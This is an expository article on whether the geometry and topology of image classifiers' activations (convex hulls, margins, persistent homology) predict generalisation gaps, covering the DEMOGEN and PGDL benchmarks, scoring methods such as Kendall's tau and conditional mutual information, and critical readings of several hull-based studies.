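# Predicting generalisation from the geometry and topology of a network's activations

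## Activations as points, the generalisation gap, and how a predictor is scored

An artificial neural network that classifies images consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before it. The last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. An activation vector is the list of a layer's activations for one input. A layer of 512 neurons turns every image into a point in a space with 512 axes, called the layer's activation space, and a training set of 50,000 images becomes a cloud of 50,000 points. In this cloud, the points for cats may form a tight clump well away from the points for dogs, or the two classes may overlap. A network whose classes form tighter, better-separated clumps might do better on new images. Researchers have tried to summarise the cloud's shape with convex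 hulls, with distances to the network's decision boundary, and with persistent homology, a method from topology.

The generalisation gap, a standard measure of how well a network carries over to new images, is its training accuracy minus its test accuracy. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on images from the same source that were not used in training. A network with 100% training accuracy and 85% test accuracy has a gap of 15 percentage points. A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained network and its training data, and is meant to be larger for networks with larger gaps. Whether the shape of the activations supplies good complexity measures has to be tested empirically, and the result depends heavily on which networks one compares and how one scores the comparison.

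Training accuracy alone is a poor guide to the gap. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues made this point in 2016, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by training networks on randomly labelled images. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) summarise the result in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*. Deep networks fit random labels with extremely high accuracy, and common regularisers (such as weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small) do not prevent this. If there are ten equally common classes and the labels are random, nothing in a new image helps to predict its label, so the network's expected test accuracy is about 10% even if its training accuracy is perfect. Its gap is then about 90 percentage points, while a network with the same training accuracy on true labels may have a gap of 10.

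Less contrived networks also differ in how well they generalise. Jiang and colleagues show three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. All three have training accuracy close to 100%, but their test accuracies are 55.2%, 70.6% and 85.1%. The worst of them had 20% of its training labels corrupted. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, report that even two networks with the same architecture and regularisation, both with 100% training accuracy, can differ by up to 20 points in test accuracy depending on the optimiser, learning rate or batch size. Something in the trained network must account for the difference, and the activations are one place to look.

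### Two clouds from one table

A table of activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, contains two quite different point clouds. A toy example with four images and three neurons is enough to show this.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cat B | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Dog A | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Dog B | 4 | 8 | 1 |

Each of the table's four rows is a point in a space with three axes. Cat A is at (1, 2, 0), about 2.4 units from Cat B and 4.5 from Dog A. Because each point has a class label, we can form the convex hull of the cats, which is the set of all weighted averages of their points. We can also measure each point's margin, which is its distance from the boundary where the network's decision changes.

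The columns of the table give three points, one per neuron, with four coordinates each. Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues (2022) use this kind of point cloud in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis*. (They call a column the neuron's activation vector, using the same phrase for a different object.) They define the distance between two neurons as $1 - |r|$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two columns. Neuron 2's activation is always twice neuron 1's, so their correlation is 1 and their distance is 0. Neuron 3 has a correlation of about 0.45 with each of the others, so its distance from each is about 0.55. The network's functional graph has the neurons as nodes and these distances as edge lengths. Persistent homology then records the distances at which groups and loops of neurons appear and vanish.

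The row and column clouds keep different information. Hulls and margins depend heavily on class labels, but the functional graph does not use them. Multiplying a neuron's activations by ten leaves every correlation unchanged but stretches the row cloud along one axis, so measures built on rows need some normalisation. The functional graph uses the absolute value of each correlation, so two neurons count as close neighbours if one always rises when the other falls. Neurons from different layers can share one column cloud because all columns have the same length, while a row cloud normally belongs to a single layer. Ballester and colleagues leave out any neuron that has the same value on every input, because its correlations are undefined. Given these differences, a finding about one cloud is not evidence about the other, even where both papers use the phrase "the topology of activations".

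### The collections of trained networks

Testing a complexity measure requires many trained networks with known generalisation gaps. Most of the work on activations uses two public collections of image classifiers.

Jiang and colleagues released the older one, DEMOGEN, with their 2018 paper on margins. It has 756 networks in three groups. The first is 216 nine-layer convolutional networks (networks whose layers slide small filters across the image) trained on CIFAR-10. The second is 216 residual networks (networks with connections that skip over some layers), each with 32 layers and trained on the same images. The third is 324 residual networks of the same design trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Within each group, the researchers varied layer width, weight decay, normalisation and data augmentation. They also varied dropout (switching off random neurons during training)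 for the convolutional networks and the learning rate for the residual ones. They trained every combination two or three times. The generalisation gaps run from 1 to 35 points in the first group, from 6 to 13.5 in the second and from 1 to 75 in the third.

Networks with small generalisation gaps are hard to produce under ordinary settings, so DEMOGEN includes some that were regularised so heavily that their training accuracy dropped. A network with 61% training accuracy and 60% test accuracy has a gap of one point, but it is a far worse classifier than one with 100% and 90%. Training accuracy therefore explains some of the variation in the gap, without any geometry. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019), which shares its first author with the DEMOGEN paper, lists this among the older study's weaknesses, along with the lack of any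 variation in depth.

The second collection comes from Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL), a competition at the 2020 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. It has 550 networks in eight tasks. Each task is a set of networks trained on the same images with different settings. The figures below come from *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024).

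| Task | Networks | Architecture | Images | Training images | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | VGG-like | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 66.8–86.3 |
| 2 | 54 | Network in Network | SVHN (house numbers) | 73,257 | 70.3–95.1 |
| 4 | 96 | Fully convolutional | CINIC-10 | 36,000 | 53.9–67.9 |
| 5 | 64 | Fully convolutional | CINIC-10 | 36,000 | 25.3–66.7 |
| 6 | 96 | Network in Network | Oxford Flowers | 2,040 | 58.4–73.9 |
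| 7 | 48 | Network in Network | Oxford Pets | 3,680 | 44.8–51.8 |
| 8 | 64 | VGG-like | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 90.4–93.6 |
| 9 | 32 | Network in Network | CIFAR-10, augmented | 50,000 | 84.4–93.1 |

All three architectures are chains of layers without skip connections. The VGG-like networks end in one or more fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Near the end, Network in Network instead averages each filter's output over the image, which saves parameters. There is no Task 3, and Tasks 4 and 5 differ only in that Task 4's networks use batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training.

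Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, ideally larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. They could develop the code on Tasks 1 and 2. The public leaderboard used Tasks 4 and 5, and Tasks 6 to 9 decided the result. The organisers removed the dropout layers and withheld the name of the optimiser, but the code could still read depth and width from the network.

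PGDL differs from DEMOGEN most in its treatment of training accuracy. To remove a confounding factor, the organisers, Jiang and colleagues, trained every network until it reached close to 100% training accuracy or a fixed training loss. With training accuracy nearly constant, the gap depends almost entirely on test accuracy. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out that ranking networks by gap is then equivalent to ranking them by test accuracy. A measure also cannot do well merely by identifying networks that failed to fit their training data.

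All eight tasks have been public since the competition ended. Mouton complains that later papers do not report the development and final tasks separately, or state that they kept either set apart while designing their measures, so some published scores may partly reflect tuning on the same networks used for scoring. The competition did not fully rule out such tuning either, since Mouton reports that entrants had three final submissions, although the draft rules allowed one.

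### Scoring a numerical prediction and a ranking

A measure such as the median margin is not in percentage points. To predict the gap itself one fits a regression, usually linear, that translates the measure into points of gap. The usual score is the coefficient of determination,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_j (\hat g_j - g_j)^2}{\sum_j (g_j - \bar g)^2},$$

where $g_j$ is the true gap of network $j$, $\hat g_j$ the predicted gap and $\bar g$ the average of the true gaps. Take four networks, A to D, with gaps of 10, 14, 18 and 22 points. The average is 16 and the denominator is 36 + 4 + 4 + 36 = 80. Predictions of 11, 13, 19 and 21 are each off by one point, so the numerator is 4 and $R^2$ is 0.95. Predicting 16 for every network gives 0. Predicting the gaps in reverse order gives −3.

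$R^2$ can be negative on networks that were not used to fit the regression, which are the ones of interest, though it cannot be negative on the networks used to fit an ordinary linear regression with a constant term. For DEMOGEN, Jiang and colleagues fitted the regression on 90% of the networks in a group, scored it on the remaining 10%, and averaged over ten such splits. Ballester and colleagues split the networks of a PGDL task in half, fitted on each half and scored on the other, and repeated this five times. $R^2$ measures error relative to the spread of the gaps. A prediction error of two points is small where gaps run from 1 to 75 but large where they run from 6 to 13.5, so values from different groups of networks are not directly comparable.

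Often one only wants the networks in the right order. Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, compares every pair. If the network with the larger gap also has the larger value of the measure, the pair agrees, and otherwise it disagrees (leaving ties aside). Then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. Four networks make six pairs. Suppose a measure, P, puts A first and D last but swaps B and C. Five pairs agree, one disagrees, and $\tau$ is 4/6, or about 0.67. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.67 means that the measure ordered five-sixths of the pairs correctly, and a $\tau$ of 0.36, which may look respectable, means 68% of the pairs where coin flips would get 50%.

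### Depth, width and spurious correlation

The four networks also have hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training. A second measure, Q, depends only on depth. Q is lower for deeper networks, with ties broken at random.

| Network | Layers | Batch size | Gap (points) | Measure P | Measure Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 32 | 10 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| B | 12 | 512 | 14 | 3 | 1 or 2 |
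| C | 6 | 32 | 18 | 2 | 3 or 4 |
| D | 6 | 512 | 22 | 4 | 3 or 4 |

Four of the six pairs differ in depth, and Q orders all four correctly. It orders the pairs A–B and C–D at random, so they contribute nothing on average. The expected $\tau$ of Q is therefore 4/6, the same as for P, although Q uses only the number of layers. Width could have the same effect. A geometric measure that rises or falls with depth or width will correlate with the gap even if the geometry has nothing to do with generalisation.

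Jiang and colleagues proposed the granulated Kendall coefficient in 2019 to deal with this. For each hyperparameter, they form small groups of networks that differ only in that hyperparameter, compute $\tau$ within each group, and average over the groups. The final score is the mean over all hyperparameters. In the toy case, the depth groups are A–C and B–D, and the batch-size groups are A–B and C–D. Measure P orders all four pairs correctly and scores 1. Measure Q scores 1 for depth and averages 0 for batch size, so its final score is 0.5. One weakness of the coefficient is that it does not count P's only error, the ordering of B and C, because those two networks differ in both settings.

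The effect is larger in real collections. *Fantastic Generalization Measures* covers more than 10,000 convolutional networks and seven hyperparameters. In that collection, a measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would reach an ordinary $\tau$ of 0.362 but a granulated score of only 0.11. This granulated score is close to 1/7, or about 0.14, the expected score for a measure that ranks networks perfectly on one hyperparameter and at chance on the other six.

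PGDL used a stricter score, based on conditional mutual information (CMI) and motivated by causal reasoning. Suppose that changing the learning rate lowers both a complexity measure and the gap. The change may affect the gap through whatever the measure captures, or it may affect the two separately. If it affects them separately, the measure should carry no information about the gap among networks with the same learning rate. The score tests for this in the following steps.

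1. Choose a set of hyperparameters to hold fixed, such as learning rate and depth, and sort the networks into groups that share those values.
2. In each group, take all pairs of networks and note two signs for each pair: whether the gap rises or falls from one network to the other, and whether the measure does.
3. Compute the mutual information between the two signs, which is the amount by which the sign of the measure reduces uncertainty about the sign of the gap, and average it over the groups.
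4. Divide by the uncertainty about the sign of the gap, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat for other sets of hyperparameters, keep the lowest result, and multiply by 100.

A measure's CMI score on a task is therefore its lowest score over the choices of which hyperparameters to hold fixed, and the competition averaged these scores over tasks. For practical reasons, the organisers limited how many hyperparameters to hold fixed at once (Mouton says the minimum is taken over all pairs of hyperparameters). In a large collection of networks, measure Q would score close to 0, because it ranks networks of the same depth in random order.

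A low score can go with a fairly good ranking. If we count each pair in both directions, the gap rises as often as it falls, and a measure that orders a share $p$ of the pairs correctly scores $100\,(1 - H(p))$ in step 4, where $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Ordering 60% of pairs correctly gives 3, 75% gives 19, five-sixths gives 35 and 90% gives 53. The competition's winning measure, which was based partly on how compact and well separated the classes' activations are, averaged 22.92 on the four final tasks, according to Mouton. If all tasks and groups were alike, that would mean it ordered about 77% of pairs correctly under the least favourable choice of what to hold fixed.

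The formula is symmetric, so ordering 25% of pairs correctly also gives 19. During the competition, an entrant, charlesmartin14 (2020), reported a related result on the PGDL forum in *explain the baseline behavior*. He or she had used a plain estimate of training accuracy as a complexity measure. It averaged 7.6 on the two public tasks, against 5.5 for sharpness, an organisers' baseline that measures how easily small changes to the weights raise the training loss. Yet in most subsets of the networks, the estimate's rank correlation with test accuracy was negative. An organiser answered that the score measures only information, not the direction of a correlation. The exchange also revealed that not all the networks had reached exactly 100% training accuracy. The organiser thought they were above 99% instead because some took practically forever to converge. charlesmartin14 objected that a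 winning entry might then rely on the few misclassified training images, which would be useful but would not explain why networks generalise. The objection seems broadly right to me, because PGDL reduced the confounding by training accuracy but did not quite remove it. Very low CMI scores should therefore count for little.

The sharpness baseline's score also depends heavily on which networks it is tested on. Sharpness-based measures performed best overall in the 2019 study. The baseline scored 10.4 on PGDL's Task 2 but only 0.5 on Task 1, even though charlesmartin14 found rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.82 within subsets of the Task 1 networks. The organiser explained that the 2019 networks resembled those in Task 2, and that nothing like Task 1 had been available at the time.

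Holding hyperparameters fixed does not settle the causal question, because one can only hold fixed what the collection varies and records. Jiang and colleagues themselves call their granulated score only a small step towards causation. Averaging is also a problem, because a good average can hide a complete failure. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argue that a theory of generalisation is only as strong as its weakest part, so they scored each of 24 measures by its worst case. They used more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, varying width, depth, learning rate and training set size. No measure beat a coin flip on this score, because each one got the direction of the change in the gap wrong every time under at least one kind of change. Most measures worked reasonably well when the training set size changed,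 but none worked well when width or depth changed, and these are the two hyperparameters most likely to alter the shape of an activation cloud directly.

A measure can be useful without being a cause of generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest training points. The length of its weight vector appears in a valid bound on its error. Yet one can double that length after training without changing any prediction, so the length cannot be what makes the classifier generalise. It is informative because of how training produced it, and it stops being informative if someone changes it afterwards. The same may hold for hulls, margins and persistence diagrams. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

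### The comparison with an ordinary test set

The obvious alternative to a complexity measure is to test the network on labelled images kept out of training. If the network's true accuracy is 90%, its measured accuracy on 1,000 such images has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1000}$, or about 0.95 percentage points. The estimated generalisation gap has the same standard error, because training accuracy is easy to compute exactly. Halving that error takes 4,000 images.

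A modest test set also ranks networks well. Suppose one network has a true accuracy of 92% and another of 90%, and that on 10% of images exactly one of them is right. The difference between their scores on the same 1,000 images then has a standard error of about one point, and the test ranks them correctly about 98 times in 100. Most pairs in PGDL's Task 1 are probably easier to rank, because accuracies there span almost 20 points. Task 8 has 64 networks within 3.2 points, so a test set of 1,000 images would put many networks with similar accuracies in the wrong order. Jiang and colleagues planned a similar baseline for the competition, the true gap with noise added, and expected few entries to beat it.

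Papers on this subject often describe their predictions as needing no test set, but for a regression that is true only of the network whose gap is being predicted. In each fold of the DEMOGEN experiments with 216 networks, the regression was fitted on about 194 other networks whose gaps had been measured on a test set. Someone with a single new network and no labelled data to spare would have to use a regression fitted on other people's networks and hope that it transfers. Ranking networks by a measure needs no regression, but it gives no accuracy figure, and the only reason to trust the ranking is that the measure ranked other networks correctly when test data was available.

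$R^2$ can also be converted into the number of labelled test images that would estimate the gap equally well. Margin distributions reached an $R^2$ of 0.90 on DEMOGEN's convolutional networks, which leaves a typical error of about 32% of the standard deviation of the gaps. If that standard deviation were 6 points, the error would be 1.9 points, and for a network near 90% accuracy, about 250 labelled test images would give an equally accurate estimate.

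*On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) replaces the missing test set with artificial images from a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce images resembling real ones, and measures the classifier's accuracy on them. On the PGDL tasks with CIFAR-10 or VGG-like networks, this method beat the top three teams by a wide margin. Mouton hesitates to call it a complexity measure because it doesn't link any property of the network to its ability to generalise. He also notes that the paper reports no scores for Tasks 6 and 7, which had too few images for tuning the generator.

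A complexity measure would be most useful for tasks with little labelled data. The PGDL version of Oxford Flowers has only 2,040 training images across 102 classes, or twenty per class, and setting aside 1,000 of them for testing would remove about half the training data. Such a measure could also help explain generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues grant that a test set gives a sharp estimate of a network's error, but they call it "essentially silent" as a theory, because it doesn't predict how the generalisation gap would change if one doubled the width or halved the training set. A property of the activations that predicted such changes would be useful even if it estimated the gap less accurately than 250 labelled images.

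## Convex hulls of each class's activations

The convex hull of a class is the set of all weighted averages of its points. It gives about the simplest outline of the class in the row cloud. In a plane, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A point is a corner of the hull if it is not a weighted average of the other points. If the classes are well separated, the activation vector of a new image might land in or near the hull of the right class.

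The distance from a point $v$ to the hull of points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$d(v) = \min_{\alpha}\ \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i \Big\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_i \ge 0,\ \ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i = 1.$$

Finding the weights that minimise the distance to $v$ is a quadratic programme, because the squared distance is quadratic in the weights and the constraints on them are linear. The programme has one unknown per training point, however many neurons the layer has. If the minimum distance is zero, the hull contains $v$.

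In the toy table of cats and dogs, a new image can be closer to a class's hull than to any of that class's data points. The hull of the two cats is the line segment from (1, 2, 0) to (2, 4, 1). A new image at (2, 3, 0) is 1.41 units from each cat but only 0.71 from the nearest point of their hull, the midpoint of the segment. The nearest point of the dogs' hull is Dog A, 3.16 units away.

*First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem* (2021) compares several ways of solving the programme. The Frank–Wolfe method, for example, keeps a current point $y$ inside the hull. At each step it finds the training point farthest in the direction from $y$ to $v$, and moves $y$ towards that point, stopping where $y$ is closest to $v$. If the training point does not reach the plane through $v$ perpendicular to that direction, no point in the hull does, so $v$ lies outside. A membership test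 can stop there, but computing the distance accurately takes more steps.

### Listing the corners

An exact description of a convex hull includes its flat faces, and the computation needed to find them grows exponentially with the dimension. In *On Geometric Structure of Activation Spaces in Neural Networks*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2019) instead approximate the hull by listing only corners. They look for a subset $E$ of a class's points such that every point of the class lies within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the hull of $E$. Their algorithm has five steps.

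1. Fill $E$ with likely corners, using a fast but rough method based on matrix factorisation.
2. List the outside points, which are the points of the class that the hull of $E$ does not contain.
3. For each outside point, work out how far the remotest outside point would be from the hull if $E$ also included this one. Add the point that makes this distance smallest.
4. Drop from $E$ any point that lies in the hull of the rest of $E$, and drop from the list any point that the hull of $E$ now contains.
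5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no point of the class is farther than $\epsilon$ from the hull.

Step 3 is slow because it tests every outside point against every other. *Computing the Approximate Convex Hull in High Dimensions* (Sartipizadeh and Vincent, 2016) introduced the greedy rule but started it from a single corner, when nearly all the points are still outside the hull. On four toy datasets in the plane, that version took 2,075 to 7,569 seconds, while the version with the rough start took 9 to 46. *Sparse Approximation via Generating Point Sets* (Blum, Har-Peled and Raichel, 2015) instead adds the point farthest from the current hull, which takes less computation because each round needs only one distance per point.

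### Every point a corner

Jia and colleagues trained one network on each of four datasets. Each network had four fully connected layers of 1,024 neurons. Two datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The other two, FOS-CS-5 and GOOGLE-8, came from a large graph of academic papers, authors and venues. An existing algorithm, DeepWalk, turned each node into 64 numbers, and the network classified the node into one of five or eight fields.

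At every layer of every network, every activation vector was a corner of its class's hull, for both training and test data. The researchers had expected some vectors to lie inside it. They suggest this may be because the networks learn something different from every input. They also found that no vector lay inside another class's hull.

For the last hidden layer, part of the second finding follows from how the network classifies. The class scores are linear functions of that layer's activations, so the region where the network predicts "cat" is convex. If the network classifies every cat correctly, the cats' hull lies inside this region, and no correctly classified dog can be in that hull. This argument does not cover misclassified inputs, but none of the 53.4% of test images that the CIFAR-10 network misclassified lay in the hull of a wrong class either. A network can therefore classify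 poorly even when no test image lies in the hull of a wrong class.

High dimension is a more likely explanation for both findings. Suppose $n$ random points are uniformly distributed in a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. Volume grows as the $d$-th power of the radius, so the part of the ball within $1/\sqrt{2}$ of the centre has $2^{-d/2}$ of the volume. For $d = 1{,}024$ this is about $10^{-154}$, so practically every point lies farther out. A plane through one such point, at right angles to the line from the centre, cuts off a cap that fits inside a ball of radius $1/\sqrt{2}$, so the cap also has at most $2^{-d/2}$ of the volume. If the cap contains no other point, the chosen point is a corner, because all weighted averages of the other points lie on the centre's side of the plane. With 5,000 points, the size of a CIFAR-10 class, the probability that at least one is not a corner is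 at most $n^2 2^{-d/2}$, which is less than $10^{-146}$.

The same bound for all 50,000 training points is below $10^{-144}$. If all 50,000 are corners of their joint hull, no point can lie in the hull of any group that excludes it, whatever the labels. Random noise with random labels would therefore reproduce both findings. Jia and colleagues knew that high-dimensional data tends to lie near the surface of a sphere, but held that this did not show whether each point was a corner of the hull. Bárány and Füredi had answered that question for random points in a $d$-dimensional ball in 1988, proving that points start to fall inside the hull of the others when there are roughly $2^{d/2}$ of them.

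Real activations are not uniform in a ball, and they may occupy far fewer than 1,024 dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used simulated data to find out which kind of dimension matters. Neither the number of axes nor the number of variables that generate the data does. What matters is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the points. One variable, an angle, is enough to generate points on a circle, yet the circle spans a plane and all its points are corners. (Balestriero and colleagues restate Bárány and Füredi's theorem as a result about whether a new point falls inside the hull, which is not quite the same. A hull can have a few inner points and still miss nearly all new ones.)

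For 5,000 points in a ball, $2^{d/2}$ exceeds the number of points once $d$ is above about 25. If a class's activations lay in a flat ten-dimensional subspace, many of them would probably be inner points, so the result of Jia and colleagues is weak evidence against such extreme flattening. It is weak because it counts only against exact flattening. If ten directions held 99.9% of the variation, tiny variations along hundreds of others could still make every point a corner. Rounding error could do the same, since the algorithm discards a point only if its computed distance is exactly zero.

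Jia and colleagues did not repeat the hull tests on raw inputs or on an untrained network. Balestriero and colleagues come closer to such a control, although they measured something different, the share of test images that falls inside the hull of the whole training set. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 features of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, at random. On CIFAR, training made hardly any difference. With 10 features, 88% of test images were inside the hull for an untrained network and 92% for one trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With 20 features the shares were 23% and 21%, and with 30 they were both zero. Training may have made some difference on MNIST, where with 20 features the trained network had 52% inside and the untrained one 21%, but these figures varied by 10 to 17 points with the choice of features.

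### Test images outside the training hull

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, tested every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image by looking for a plane that separates it from the training set. He found one for every image, both in raw pixels and after a wavelet transform, which re-expresses an image as patterns of different sizes and positions. He then trained a residual network on CIFAR-10. All the test images were still outside the training set's convex hull in the layers before and after the last pooling step, which have 4,096 and 64 dimensions respectively. They were therefore also outside the hull of every class, since the training set's hull contains each class's hull.

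Distance from the hull was more informative than membership in it. In pixel space, the farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter of 13,621. The nearest point of the hull was a weighted average of only a few training images, 26 in one case, and the difference between that point and the test image tended to show the object in the picture. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels of all the images, the test images were again outside the hull but much farther from it, so only distance distinguished photographs from noise. He describes the increase as "orders of magnitude", which seems too strong, since two images of this size can be at most about 14,100 units apart.

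Yousefzadeh concludes that a network has to extrapolate moderately. Many decision boundaries fit the same training set but can differ widely outside its convex hull. He argues that having more parameters than needed lets a network shape the boundary there, and that the training procedure determines which shape it takes.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that activations have a simpler structure than their number of axes suggests. He trained an autoencoder on the activations of the last hidden layer, which had 128 neurons, in several networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. An autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. When he fed the reconstructions back into the classifier, eight numbers, or even four, were enough to preserve its accuracy. In compressed spaces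 of up to eight dimensions, almost all test images were inside the convex hull of the training images, and with sixteen dimensions about half were.

This does not contradict Yousefzadeh's result, because an autoencoder bends the space. A point inside the hull in one set of coordinates can therefore be outside it in another. Suppose two neurons respond most strongly to different angles of a line, and the training set contains two angles. Any angle between them is in the hull of the two angles. In the plane of the two neurons' activations, the intermediate angles trace a curve, but the hull is the straight segment between the curve's ends, so those angles can fall outside it.

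In the sixteen-dimensional spaces, Bonnasse-Gahot tried to predict which test images the network would classify correctly, using both hull membership and distance to the nearest training point. Distance was the main predictor, and the effect of membership was not reliable across networks and datasets. Test images just outside the hull were likely to be classified correctly if a training image was close by, while images inside the hull were more error-prone if there was no training image nearby.

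### Classifying by the nearest hull

Jia and colleagues' other main experiment used distances, so the objection about corners does not apply to it directly. For each test input, they computed the distance from its activation vector to the hull of each class's training vectors in the same layer, and predicted the class with the nearest hull. The table gives the test accuracies, in per cent, of this method, the network itself and k-nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the closest training examples. They ran k-nearest neighbours directly on the datasets.

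| Dataset | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Network | k-nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.3 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.2 | 51.9 | 50.8 | 49.4 | 46.6 | 34.0 |
| FOS-CS-5 | 67.8 | 67.5 | 67.2 | 66.6 | 59.4 | 63.8 |
| GOOGLE-8 | 93.9 | 94.8 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 95.5 |

Jia and colleagues claim that the nearest-hull classifier beats the network on every test set at all four layers, but in their own figures it loses on GOOGLE-8 by 1.2 points at layer 1 and 0.3 at layer 2. It wins on GOOGLE-8 by 0.3 points at layer 3 and 0.4 at layer 4, but with 10,000 test items each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so these small differences could easily be noise. On the other three datasets the classifier wins at every layer, by as much as 8.4 points on FOS-CS-5.

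The networks were weak baselines. k-nearest neighbours, which doesn't train a network, beat them on MNIST, FOS-CS-5 and GOOGLE-8. The CIFAR-10 network reached 46.6% accuracy, far below the 66.8% of the worst network in PGDL's CIFAR-10 tasks, though those networks were convolutional. Any improvement over these badly overfitted networks may therefore not extend to good ones.

On every dataset except GOOGLE-8, accuracy is highest at layer 1 and falls with each further layer. Jia and colleagues infer that one could keep the first layer and remove the rest of the network. But they did not run the nearest-hull classifier on the raw inputs, so the first layer may be unnecessary too, which seems likely for MNIST. Yousefzadeh and Huang (2020), in *Using Wavelets and Spectral Methods to Study Patterns in Image-Classification Datasets*, mention in a footnote that choosing the nearest class hull in wavelet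 space gives more than 97% accuracy on MNIST. Yousefzadeh later reported more than 98.5% in a reduced space of 100 wavelet coefficients, which matches the 98.3% at layer 1 without using a network. A similar test on raw pixels or an untrained layer would be needed to tell whether training contributes to the 52.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### The claim about overfitting

Jia and colleagues also propose the nearest-hull classifier as a more reliable indicator of overfitting. The CIFAR-10 network has a generalisation gap of 48.1 points (94.7% training accuracy against 46.6% test accuracy), while the classifier's gap at layer 4 is only 12.9 points (62.3% against 49.4%). The two gaps are not comparable, because the researchers left each training point out of its own class's hull when classifying it. This makes the classifier's training accuracy closer to an estimate of test accuracy, whereas the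 network's training accuracy measures fit to examples it has seen.

The comparable figure follows from the paper's other results. If the hull of the tested point's own class included that point, the point's distance to that hull would be zero. Its distance to every other class's hull would be positive, since no vector lay inside another class's hull, so the classifier's training accuracy would be 100% at every layer. The table compares the gaps in percentage points.

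| Dataset | Network | Hull, point left out (layers 1 to 4) | Hull, point included (range over layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 1.7–2.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.1 | 4.2, 6.4, 10.3, 12.9 | 47.8–50.6 |
| FOS-CS-5 | 20.3 | 6.0, 5.6, 5.8, 6.4 | 32.2–33.4 |
| GOOGLE-8 | 4.1 | 2.4, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 | 4.5–6.1 |

Compared like for like, the nearest-hull classifier overfits about as much as the network on CIFAR-10 and more on both graph datasets. It overfits less than the network only on MNIST.

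On CIFAR-10, the leave-one-out gap grows from 4.2 points at layer 1 to 12.9 at layer 4. For raw pixels this gap should be close to zero, because a training image left out of the hull is equivalent to a test image. In a trained network, however, the left-out image and its label still helped to set the weights, and training may have pushed its activation vector towards its own class in a way that does not carry over to new images. On this reading, the gap measures how differently a layer represents training images and new ones, and the CIFAR-10 network did most of its memorising in the later layers. The evidence comes from a single network, though, and on the two graph datasets the gap is about the same at every layer.

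Even if the reading is right, it does not yield a complexity measure. Computing the gap requires labelled test data, which one could use to measure the network's generalisation gap directly. Leave-one-out accuracy needs only training data, but it would mislead on its own, since on CIFAR-10 it rises from 56.4% to 62.3% through the layers while test accuracy falls from 52.2% to 49.4%. Jia and colleagues also did not compare many networks trained on the same data. Ranking their four networks by leave-one-out gap at layer 4 gives nearly the same order as ranking them by generalisation gap (only MNIST and GOOGLE-8 swap places), but the difficulty of the datasets could explain that. The experiment provides no $R^2$, Kendall's $\tau$ or CMI score to compare with those of other measures.

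### When hulls meet, and the link to linear margins

Two classes' hulls can overlap even if neither hull contains any of the other class's activation vectors. If two cats are at (0, 0) and (2, 2) and two dogs are at (0, 2) and (2, 0), the hulls are the diagonals of a square. They cross at (1, 1), so no straight line separates the cats from the dogs. The finding that no vector lies in another class's hull therefore does not show that the hulls are disjoint, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge.

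Disjointness is the more useful property. Two finite sets of points have disjoint hulls exactly when a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions) separates them. Unlike being a corner, disjointness is not guaranteed for the numbers of points involved. By Radon's theorem, which Adams, Farnell and Story (2020) apply to linear classifiers, any $n + 2$ points in $n$ dimensions can be divided into two groups whose hulls meet. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, any 1,026 points can therefore be labelled so that no hyperplane separates the two classes, and two CIFAR-10 classes together have 10,000 training images.

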